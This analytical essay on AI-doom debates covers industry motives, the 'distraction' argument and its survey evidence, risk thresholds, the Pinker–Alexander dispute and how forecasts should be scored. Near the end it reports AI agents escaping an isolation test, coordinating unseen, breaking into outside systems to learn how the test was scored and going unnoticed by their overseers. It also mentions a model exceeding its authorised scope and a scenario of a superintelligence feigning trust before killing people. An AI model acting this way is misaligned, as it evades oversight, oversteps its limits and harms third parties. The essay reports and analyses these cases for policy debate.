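In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted liquor shops to close on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the same law because they sold liquor illegally. Andreessen applied the idea to AI in his June 2023 essay, casting sincere campaigners as the Baptists and company heads who want protection from competition as the bootleggers. The comparison explains how a law can attract both kinds of supporter, but it is not evidence about whether the sincere ones are right.

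Whether the second premise is true depends on how legislators draft the rule. A licence for anyone who trains a model would hurt small firms most, whereas a limit that applies above a very large amount of computation would restrict only the biggest, as the pause proposed in 2023 would have done. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill aimed at the largest models, arguing, according to Swoboda and colleagues, that it overlooked risks from smaller ones. Even a limit on only the largest models could protect the leading companies, because competitors could not overtake them while they kept selling their existing models.

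Open models, which anyone can download and change, are a harder case. Townhall's *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026) argues that they cannot survive under a law that requires a central gatekeeper, and that they are one of the strongest defences against a few companies controlling AI. People who fear misuse can object that nobody can recall a copy. Legislators would have to choose between the dangers of misuse and concentrated control even if OpenAI and Anthropic had no commercial interests. The companies that defend open models have commercial interests too. The Dossier names Nvidia as one of these companies, and Nvidia sells chips to the people who train and run such models.

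Vance told the companies that if they are building Frankenstein, they should stop. A company could answer that if it stopped alone, its rivals would carry on, so only a rule that binds everyone would help. This is a real problem, and a sincere company would have good reason to ask for such a rule, but a company that never meant to stop could give the same answer.

Observers can learn more from a bill with definite clauses, because they can see whether a company supports rules that cost it more than they cost its rivals, and whether it accepts evaluators it did not choose. The industry can also influence lawmakers before anyone drafts a bill. If lawmakers adopt the industry's view of AI, they may write rules that suit the industry without being asked. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024,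 classifying the witnesses and looking for the dominant ideas about the technology.

### Warners without a stake, and companies on the other side

Both charges are strongest against people with money in an AI company. Hinton, however, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers, and *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) reports that more than 100 professors of AI signed the Statement on AI Risk. The warnings also predate the companies' products. Wiener gave his in 1949, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine that could improve itself might leave human intelligence far behind. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* a year before OpenAI was founded, so OpenAI cannot have invented the idea for publicity, although it could have taken it up because it was useful.

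Few of the people who warn are completely independent. Professors may gain grants and attention when their subject seems urgent, and two of the most influential donors to AI safety, Moskovitz and Tallinn, invested early in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates are not raising the alarm to help AI companies. But he saw a real risk of many people in the movement "being too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would badly hurt the companies. If he is right, the concern is that advocates ask for too little, rather than that they exaggerate the danger.

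Some companies have also paid for campaigns against these advocates. The Inquirer reported in April 2026 that Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump were backing super PACs, American political funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums. The funds attacked AI safety advocates as "doomers" who impede American progress and promote regulation that would favour Anthropic. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI simply profits from fear, because the company was helping to pay for attacks on the people who spread it. OpenAI might want to frighten customers while keeping voters calm, but a critic who argues this has to explain how it could do both. The attacks also directed the capture charge at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI and Meta.

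Sacrifices are better evidence of a company's sincerity than statements, provided that an insincere company would not make the same sacrifices. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out in September 2026 that none of the companies endorsing a slower pace had named a model it would delay, but it also reported that Anthropic had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some higher-risk training. Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

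A company that gives up a release loses revenue and lets rivals catch up, which is hard to explain as marketing. It could still have ordinary commercial reasons for holding a model back, since a model that exceeds its instructions is a faulty product and might lead to lawsuits. It could also boast that the model was too powerful to sell. Merchant complained in 2023 that OpenAI had justified keeping its code private in much this way. The best evidence of sincere concern would be a long delay to a product that worked well and that customers were waiting for.

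### What a motive can show

A speaker's motive affects how much a warning should change a listener's estimate of the danger. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. A chief executive who would warn the public in any case, because warnings help sales, gives the listener no information, so the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. But if an independent professor is three times as likely to give a warning when AI is dangerous as when it is safe, her warning triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent.

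Exposing the executive's motive gives the listener reason to disregard his warning, but not to think the risk is lower than they thought before he spoke. A company's warning would be evidence of safety only if companies warned more readily about safe products than about dangerous ones. The professor's warning counts as much as before, unless she was relying on the executive's word.

Motives, like the origins of a belief, matter most when listeners have to take a claim on trust. If a company reports that a model broke out of a test and shares the records, outsiders can check the claim, which they cannot do with an executive's p(doom). Price adds that people who feel threatened by a warning often attack the character of whoever gives it. He thinks institutions should ignore such attacks unless they bear on the warning's credibility.

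Reassurance deserves the same scrutiny. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has dismissed the doomers' campaign as "made up", according to the Dossier. His commercial interest in calming people is at least as obvious as Altman's supposed interest in frightening them, but neither interest settles whether AI is dangerous.

### Present harms and future ones

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It compared warnings of an AI doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand. Price, who thought it reckless to dismiss so grave a risk, quotes the editorial's claim that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial also blamed doomsday talk for feeding a race between nations and letting a narrow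 group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, research director at DAIR, and Emily Bender list neglected harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They also describe the repetitive and often traumatic work of contractors who label data to keep a chatbot's worst output from the public. In their view, companies direct regulators away from these harms and towards imaginary scenarios. They cite the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023, which they call toothless and which hinted at theoretical apocalyptic threats.

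Critics disagree about where the distraction happens. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) explains it psychologically, saying that bias and lost privacy seem trivial next to human annihilation. University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes an article by the bioethicist Nancy Jecker and colleagues, who think the public also loses sight of AI's benefits. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, told Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* that the warnings distract regulators as well as the public. Bristow and colleagues report a concern about money and careers among ethics researchers, who think the other side has been better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential positions. Evidence about whether the public is distracted may show little about whether foundations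 or legislatures are.

The word "distraction" also implies that attention has moved to something less important. Hanna and Bender can call extinction a distraction because they consider machines that destroy humanity a fantasy. A reader who thinks the danger is serious could agree that attention has moved and be glad of it. The factual question is whether talk of extinction makes people do less about present harms.

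### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from what critics had written in the press:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate debate on AI policy while advocating self-regulation. It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks. It leads politicians to aim their proposals at future AI.
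2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI does today.
3. It therefore distracts from those harms.

For each effect, they considered whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. The evidence on investment described above did not establish a cause. Executives are prominent, but they have dominated policy discussions in many industries because they have money and power. Many academics, politicians and members of civil society also signed the Statement on AI Risk.

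They found little sign that companies steer every discussion towards the future. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. A company with a brand to protect has to respond to present harms. Frightening politicians about the future would also be risky for the company, because they might regulate it sooner.

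Politicians have also continued to address present harms. Newsom signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes in the same year he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, and Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Britain's AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues think this is natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits prioritise global warming over local air pollution.

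They reject the second premise because attention is not always a fixed quantity. A rule made for current systems may also reduce the chance of a later catastrophe, and worry about one AI risk may make people look for others. They point out that Google searches about AI ethics held steady or grew and funders kept supporting ethics organisations. But they accept that some choices conflict. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean up their training data, which someone worried about superintelligence may consider useless.

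These examples are strong evidence against the claim that politicians have forgotten present harms, but weaker evidence against the claim that they pay those harms somewhat less attention. Legislators spent time on the California bill before it reached Newsom, and they could have spent that time on something else. A critic also doesn't need to show all four effects, since any one of them might cause some distraction. In most of the cases, Swoboda and colleagues show only that nobody has established a causal link, so there may still be one.

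### What 10,800 people thought after reading the headlines

In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments to test whether the public is distracted. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. The first experiment, in February, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All were recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and nobody took part twice. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology but were not otherwise representative of either country's population.

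One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks. A second group read about its immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in style. In the February study, participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In the May study, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. Participants in the June study gave all three ratings.

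The table shows the estimated effect of the existential headlines. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, enough that some would probably pass that test by chance, so they also calculated stricter, adjusted p-values.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
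|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
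| Capability, immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, most clearly on the five-point scale. They did not make people think it less capable of causing immediate harm, and in February they made people think it more capable of this too. In June, participants in every group rated immediate risks higher than existential ones for both capability and likelihood. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which would be surprising if they were picturing human extinction.

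The May result for impact is the exception. People who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten, as the *BMJ* article's explanation predicts. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. That does not show there was no effect, so the May study alone would leave the question open.

The June study gives a reason to doubt that effect. It found a small difference in the other direction, and its p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points would fit the June data poorly. But the June study did not repeat May's exactly. May's participants included Britons and rated one statement in each category, while June's were all American and rated every statement. A small or occasional effect remains possible.

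The paper's title is blunter than these results. Hoes and Gilardi report finding no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Hoes was also careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

### Journalists, legislators and funders

People can rate both kinds of risk highly without having to choose between them. But an editor has limited pages, a legislature limited sitting days and a foundation a limited budget, so more for one subject can mean less for another. Participants also answered a survey after reading five headlines, whereas officials may hear warnings about extinction for years from people they know and trust. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in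 institutions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

To test whether warnings about advanced AI distract journalists from other harms, a researcher could start by counting stories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage of AI risks across countries and political leanings, and the same categories could be tracked over time. New AI products were also changing the news around the time of the Statement on AI Risk, so comparing the months before and after it would not be enough. It would help to find warnings that got little coverage only because an election or an earthquake happened on the same day. If coverage of bias and surveillance fell less after those warnings than after widely reported ones, that would suggest distraction.

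Some indirect evidence already exists for legislators. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by AI committees in American states with research on how people interact with computers. Misinformation came up in 44 per cent of the committee reports and 46 per cent of the relevant papers, and excessive reliance on AI came up in 27 per cent of the reports and 32 per cent of the papers. The committees put significantly less emphasis on unlikely but very serious dangers than the researchers did. These state politicians had evidently not become preoccupied with such dangers, though the study describes its counts as only a rough proxy for attention. A direct test would offer a briefing on extinction risk to a random half of legislators' offices and a briefing on an unrelated subject to the rest, then compare what the two groups did about present harms over the following year.

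Grant records could show whether funders moved money away from present harms, but only if they are compared with grants for similar work. Suppose grants for work on algorithmic bias rose by 10 per cent after 2023, while grants for similar work on online privacy rose by 30 per cent. The work on bias might still have lost money that it would otherwise have received. The source of the money also matters. A foundation that cuts its ethics programme to pay for research on extinction has moved money away from present harms, but a donor like Tallinn, who came to AI because he feared extinction, might never have paid for the ethics work.

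Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the large sums going to opposing camps have polarised the field. She thinks policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Such counts could miss this danger, because lawmakers in that position could mention bias as often as before and still fail to pass a law against it.

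## What a claim of urgency says, and what missed dates do to it

Hanna and Bender think wrongful arrests need attention now, and Hubinger thinks the same of extinction, but the two could be called urgent for different reasons. Someone who calls the danger from AI urgent may mean that the harm is severe, likely, near or irreversible, or that acting now would work better than acting later. Most warnings combine several of these claims, and listeners easily take evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

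Coxon's resignation post, quoted in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, is typical. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The outcome he describes is severe and near, but "could" gives no probability. Hubinger then put the probability above 10 per cent within a decade, and Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this was "not unreasonable". A government cannot work out from the date or the probability what to do, or whether doing it this year would help.

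### An argument for acting now

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that AI safety has no standard argument for them to answer. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, and critics have told them that their work will destroy the world. With the five claims as premises, an argument they could answer would be:

1. Advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.
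2. The chance of this is too large to ignore.
3. It could happen within a few years.
4. Nobody could undo it.
5. Measures taken now would reduce the danger more than the same measures taken later.
6. Governments and companies should therefore act now.

Any of the premises can be false while the others are true. If AI were about to put millions of people permanently out of work but could never kill anyone, the harm would be near, likely and hard to reverse. It would justify retraining and benefits, but hardly an international halt to AI development.

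Whether people need to start preparing for a danger now depends on how the time left compares with the time preparation takes. If people will build a dangerous AI in 25 years, and learning to control it takes 30, they are already late, even though the danger is far off. Nearness alone is not a reason to start either, since nothing anyone began today would stop a comet due to hit tomorrow.

Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur who worried about AI doom in 2016 and has since changed his mind, rejects the claim of irreversibility. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, he told Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, that bad things can happen short of extinction, "and then we get an opportunity to stop things". Shapira answered that this would require a big red button, and that he could not see anyone at the AI companies holding one. Korman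 thought another company might raise the alarm, and that if OpenAI had lost control by then, the president could order a drone strike. He is predicting that failures people can survive will come before any that they can't. If he is right, there is less reason to halt development before anything has gone wrong, but somebody would still have to create a way to stop it before it was needed.

A reader can also accept the first four premises and still prefer to wait. Researchers will understand a dangerous system better when they have something like it to test, and a law written for the wrong technology may be hard to repeal. Against waiting, Price cites Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who point out that decisions about a technology can heavily constrain later ones. Once banks and armies depend on a system, it is much harder to switch off. Whether waiting is better depends on the measure.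 A government loses little by training inspectors too early, but it would struggle to write a good permanent ban on a kind of system that nobody has built.

### How small a probability is enough

Price's rule of "big bang, low bar" is that the worse a disaster would be, the less probable it needs to be to warrant concern. This rule would lower the standard for the second premise so far that few people could reject it. He cites the philosopher Heather Douglas's observation that institutions already set the bar according to how bad each kind of mistake would be. An emergency room treats many healthy patients as possible heart attack cases because missing a real heart attack could be fatal. A criminal court does the reverse and lets some guilty people go because it considers convicting the innocent worse.

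Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on four quantities: the probability of the disaster (*p*), the loss it would cause (*L*), the fraction of the risk the precaution removes (*r*), and the loss the precaution itself would cause (*C*). On average, the precaution is worth taking when *r* × *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *p* is 1 per cent, *L* is eight billion lives, and a pause in AI development would remove a tenth of the risk, the pause saves eight million lives on average. If it also delayed medicines that would have saved ten million people, it would do more harm than good, unless one counts future generations as longtermists do. Price's principle, which is about *p* and *L*, can put a danger on the agenda, but choosing a policy also requires estimates of *r* and *C*, and people who agree about the danger may disagree widely about those.

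Critics object that such a low threshold justifies too many alarms. If people raised one for every danger just above Price's crude limit of 1 in 10 million, nearly all of the alarms would be false, and the public would reasonably stop listening. Alarms can also call for opposite actions. One person may fear that a careless company will build an uncontrollable AI unless governments impose a pause, while another fears that a pause would give a dictatorship the lead. Both dangers exceed the threshold, and the principle doesn't help people choose between them. Price relies on experts to filter out invented dangers, which helps reduce the number of alarms but doesn't resolve the conflict between them.

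A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum doubts, in *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, that such probabilities deserve any weight in policy. The post cites Philip Tetlock's forecasting research as showing that specialists consistently overestimate the risks from their own field and that forecasts quickly lose accuracy as they reach further ahead. The critic thinks forecasts beyond about five years are almost useless to a government. Price answers a similar objection by noting that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either. When doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to work with rough estimates. Tetlock's findings are a good reason to lower a specialist's estimate of 20 per cent, perhaps to 2 per cent, but they don't justify lowering it to zero.

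Even a low estimate of the risk can justify some action. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, thought that a reasonable person who believed the risk was small would still want at least modest resources spent on it. In 2018 that meant paying for research. The demands of 2026 are much harder to justify with a small probability, because they would cost companies and their customers a great deal.

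### Pinker's objections and Alexander's reply

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Freitas-Groff was answering, has argued against fears of extinction by AI since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he thinks formal debates reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward zingers. He accepted that AI is dangerous but maintained that most of the doomer scenarios are "preposterous". In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduced a podcast with Pinker by asking what "superintelligence" means, whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, and where the precise-sounding odds of extinction come from.

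Pinker thinks doomers treat intelligence as a single scale of power that runs from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent again. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. Today's systems beat people at some tasks and lose at others, but if they keep improving, he expects them to overtake people even at the tasks they do worst. He compares Pinker's argument to a joke paper from 2017 that claimed to prove that no machine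 could be larger than a human because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

Alexander's examples refute the idea that nobody can rank minds at all, but they are less effective against Pinker's point about knowledge. A machine cleverer than every biologist would still have to wait for its cell cultures to grow. That delay protects people only if the machine needs the results to overpower them. To settle this, Alexander and Pinker would have to argue about particular ways a machine could overpower people.

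Alexander also reviews Pinker's record and says that Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that language models would become much more intelligent, and was wrong each time. Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable they would become and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them, according to IT之家's Chinese summary of his letter, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. These misses should lower confidence in his forecasts of what AI will be able to do more than in his claim that a very able system would have no reason to turn on people.

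Pinker has long mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". A reader commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a page about a 2022 exchange, objected that Pinker seemed unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would find the same means useful, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. On this argument, a system could seek power without lusting for it, because power would help it finish almost any task. Pinker's criticism is stronger against the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. That story assumes a system that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences, which engineers may never build. Defenders of instrumental convergence therefore have to show that the argument also holds for systems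 with many goals and some restraint.

In 2023 Pinker called the case for doom a chain of abstract reasoning that adds "one dubious assumption after another", in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). Arithmetic supports this complaint. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen, and each has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is about 3 per cent. That is much lower than many published values of p(doom), but about 300,000 times Price's limit of 1 in 10 million. For the probability to fall below that limit, each of the five steps would need a probability of about 4 per cent or less. A sceptic who accepts anything like Price's standard therefore has to show that the assumptions are nearly all false, not just dubious.

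Pinker rejects the numbers as "moods with decimal points". Robbins (2026), in the satirical *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, awards him the point. Alexander's own figure is not very stable. He gave 20 per cent in June 2026, while Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes him at between one in five and one in three. If the catastrophe happens, no one will be left to score anyone's p(doom). But people can score the same forecasters on earlier events, such as what the next model can do, and trust those with good records more. Pinker comes close to this in his letter when he suggests that bets should be about verifiable predictions.

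Pinker's last complaint is that alarm may defeat its own purpose. In a passage of *Enlightenment Now* quoted in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*, he asks why anyone would make sacrifices for a doomed world. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that they had to focus on looking after themselves and those they loved. The survey cannot show that warnings made them feel this way, and someone who agrees with that statement can still vote for a treaty.

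Robbins notes that Alexander and Pinker both consider AI dangerous, want it regulated and oppose a ban. However, Alexander wants international agreements to slow AI down, while Pinker, who worries about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents, wants careful safety engineering under independent oversight. An official who can't decide between a p(doom) of 25 per cent and one near zero could start with independent oversight, which Alexander would be unlikely to oppose.

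### What a quiet year proves

Sceptics often point out that the predicted disaster has not happened. If a forecaster correctly puts the chance of a disaster at 5 per cent, no disaster will follow 19 times in 20, so a public that treats every missing disaster as a false alarm will usually condemn an accurate warning. But if the forecaster gave 100 such warnings about separate dangers and none came true, that would be strong evidence of exaggeration, because accurate warnings would produce such a record less than 1 per cent of the time.

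A warning about a continuing danger is even harder to refute. A warner might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 per cent a year and a sceptic at 0.1 per cent, and a listener might think each equally likely to be right. If the warner is right, the chance of five years without a catastrophe is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90 per cent. If the sceptic is right, it is about 99.5 per cent. Five quiet years are likely on either view, so they should lower the listener's estimate that the warner is right only from 50 to about 48 per cent. Lowering it to 10 per cent would take more than a century without a catastrophe.

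A confident forecast with a date is much easier to refute. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90 per cent chance of happening by the end of a certain year, and a sceptic gives it 10 per cent. If the year ends without the event, a listener who trusted both equally should lower their trust in the forecaster from 50 to 10 per cent, because the forecaster gave that outcome a 10 per cent chance and the sceptic gave it 90. The table applies the same rule to two more cases, each starting from equal trust.

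| Warner's forecast | Sceptic's forecast | What happens | Trust in the warner afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 0.1% a year | Five quiet years | 48% |
| 10% within a decade | 1% within a decade | A quiet decade | 48% |
| 15% in one named year | 3% in that year | The year passes | 47% |
| 90% by a named year | 10% by that year | The year passes | 10% |

The second row is close to Hubinger's estimate. He thought a decade in which nothing terrible happened was the most likely outcome, so such an outcome by 2036 would not show that he was wrong, though his critics will be tempted to say it does. Those quiet years would barely weaken his forecast, but they would give it almost no support either, so he needs other evidence to persuade sceptics.

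A warning can also prevent the event it describes. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?* (Shapira, 2026), a participant at a June 2026 conference suggested to Shapira that people like him would point out the danger, humanity would respond sanely, and the dangerous AI would therefore not come soon. Shapira replied that "humanity is generally insane". This possibility matters for scoring forecasts, because a missed date is little evidence about the forecaster if governments slowed development before it passed. Audiences may not take this into account. A *New York Times* essay, summarised for Romanian readers in Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, observed that anyone who extends a rising line and calls it humanity's possible fate starts to look like a prophet, even if they aim to avoid that fate.

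### GPT-5 and the dates that moved

GPT-5 was the first big public test of this kind. Before its release in August 2025, Altman said it felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert" in any subject, and many people expected a large step towards AGI. The model set benchmark records, but it had a string of technical bugs, and many users found it worse in daily use. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, joined Sacks in rejecting the idea of imminent AGI, which he wrote was "now effectively proven wrong".

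It was a disappointing product, which is fair evidence against anyone who had confidently expected AGI in 2025 or 2026, but most forecasters had not. One weak release should have changed little for someone who expected AGI within 20 years. The judgement also soon looked hasty, because by the time Alexander replied to Pinker, OpenAI had released GPT-6 and claimed that a still newer model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

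The advocates interviewed for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* after GPT-5 mostly said that their own predicted dates had moved slightly later. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher, was relieved: "Thank God we have more time". Several also said that their case had never depended on near dates. Russell said that it "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that people in AI used to expect AGI to be many decades away, and now mostly expect it in anywhere from a few years to 20. She thought that many people should be working on the problem now even if AGI might take 30 years.

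This reply is sound for Russell and Toner, whose argument depends on how long preparation takes. It doesn't work for Shapira, whose case for doom begins with the claim that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, or for Coxon, who named the end of the decade. An advocate who uses a near date to demand emergency measures can't call the date inessential once it has passed. Without the date, there is still a case for research, inspectors and treaties, but a much weaker one for stopping this year.

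The best-known dated forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Kokotajlo was the lead author, and Alexander was a co-author. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people trust it, brings them cures and prosperity, and then kills them with biological weapons. In November 2026, Pinker reminded readers that 2027, which its authors had called their "modal (most likely) year", was about six weeks away. He acknowledged that their median estimates were "somewhat longer".

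The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone might give 2027 a 15 per cent chance and every other year less, and still think the event will more likely than not come after 2029. If 2027 then passes quietly, trust in that forecaster should hardly change, as the table shows. Pinker also links the date to the deaths too quickly. In the passage he quotes, the AI kills people in mid-2030, so survival through 2027 would not contradict the story. But the story's title includes the year, and readers who remember only the title understandably expect something to happen then.

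In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its scenario, AI 2027, and found that AI had advanced at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace on the measures it could quantify. If that pace continued, an event predicted for two years after publication would take just over three. That is a substantial error for anyone planning a policy around 2027, but it is small compared with the gap between the project's forecast and those of people who expect AGI in the second half of the century.

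Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but revisions become suspicious when they always go the same way. Someone who postpones an event by a year every year could have predicted the next postponement and should have included it in the forecast already. Predicted dates for AGI have moved in both directions. By Toner's account, they became much earlier in the years after ChatGPT appeared, and then, for most of the advocates interviewed, slightly later in 2025.

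In 2026 experts still disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in April and May, using a demanding definition that requires AI to beat all but the best professionals at nearly every desk job. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting events) in 2047. In July, the estimate on the forecasting website Metaculus, which uses a different definition, was October 2032. The institute thinks recent test results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Even 2050 falls within the 30 years that Toner considers soon enough to justify starting work. But someone who wants an immediate halt has to rely on the earlier dates, or on evidence that today's systems are dangerous.

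### The Hugging Face break-in

Some evidence of that second kind arrived in July 2026. A large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, escaped a test that was supposed to isolate them from one another. According to Singal's *Will AI Kill You?*, they found ways to communicate and coordinate that OpenAI had not anticipated, and broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face told it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently more to learn how the test was scored than to do damage. Singal, who openly supports effective altruism, was surprised by how tightly OpenAI had limited METR's access.

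Before the break-in, people who warned about loss of control relied mainly on forecasts, thought experiments and laboratory tests. Now they could cite an event outside the laboratory, with a victim and records. It supports part of their account of how a catastrophe could begin, because the agents ignored their limits while pursuing an ordinary task, which required no malice. It also shows that this kind of failure has already happened. But nobody died, and breaking into a company's computers is very far from killing everyone, so the break-in is little evidence of how severe such failures could become.

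How far the break-in should change anyone's mind depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose a warner had given a 60 per cent chance of such an incident by the end of 2026 and a sceptic 20 per cent. A listener who had trusted them equally should now put a 75 per cent chance on the warner being right. At the annual risks in the first example, it would take about 57 quiet years to cancel that shift. But Pinker counts cyberattacks and unconstrained agents among the real dangers of AI. If he would also have said 60 per cent, the break-in is no reason to prefer Alexander's view of extinction to his.

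The public argument changed anyway. Singal describes a steady stream of reports over the summer of other break-ins, most by OpenAI's models, followed by Coxon's resignation, which he considers the tipping point. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira lists several official responses, including the testimony that Chris Painter of METR gave to the US Senate on 30 September about incidents involving AI agents. Senators can examine such incidents in a way they cannot examine a p(doom), by asking who was monitoring the agents and why the monitoring failed.

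Korman and Shapira could each cite the break-in as evidence for their side. As Korman would predict, people survived the failure and could learn from it, and another company raised the alarm. Shapira could answer that Hugging Face noticed because it was under attack, and that the company in charge of the agents, the only one that could have stopped them early, did not know anything was wrong.

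## What fear, hope and everyday harms do in messages to the public

The Hugging Face break-in gave advocates a true story to tell. When a research firm described it to focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans in August 2026, most participants had never heard of it and many were horrified, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Advocates who want to win over such people have to decide whether to stress the danger of extinction, the hope of preventing it, or nearer harms such as lost jobs and chatbots that hurt children. Researchers and campaigners have tested all of these on the public, and their results look contradictory largely because the tests measured different things.

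### When a frightening message works

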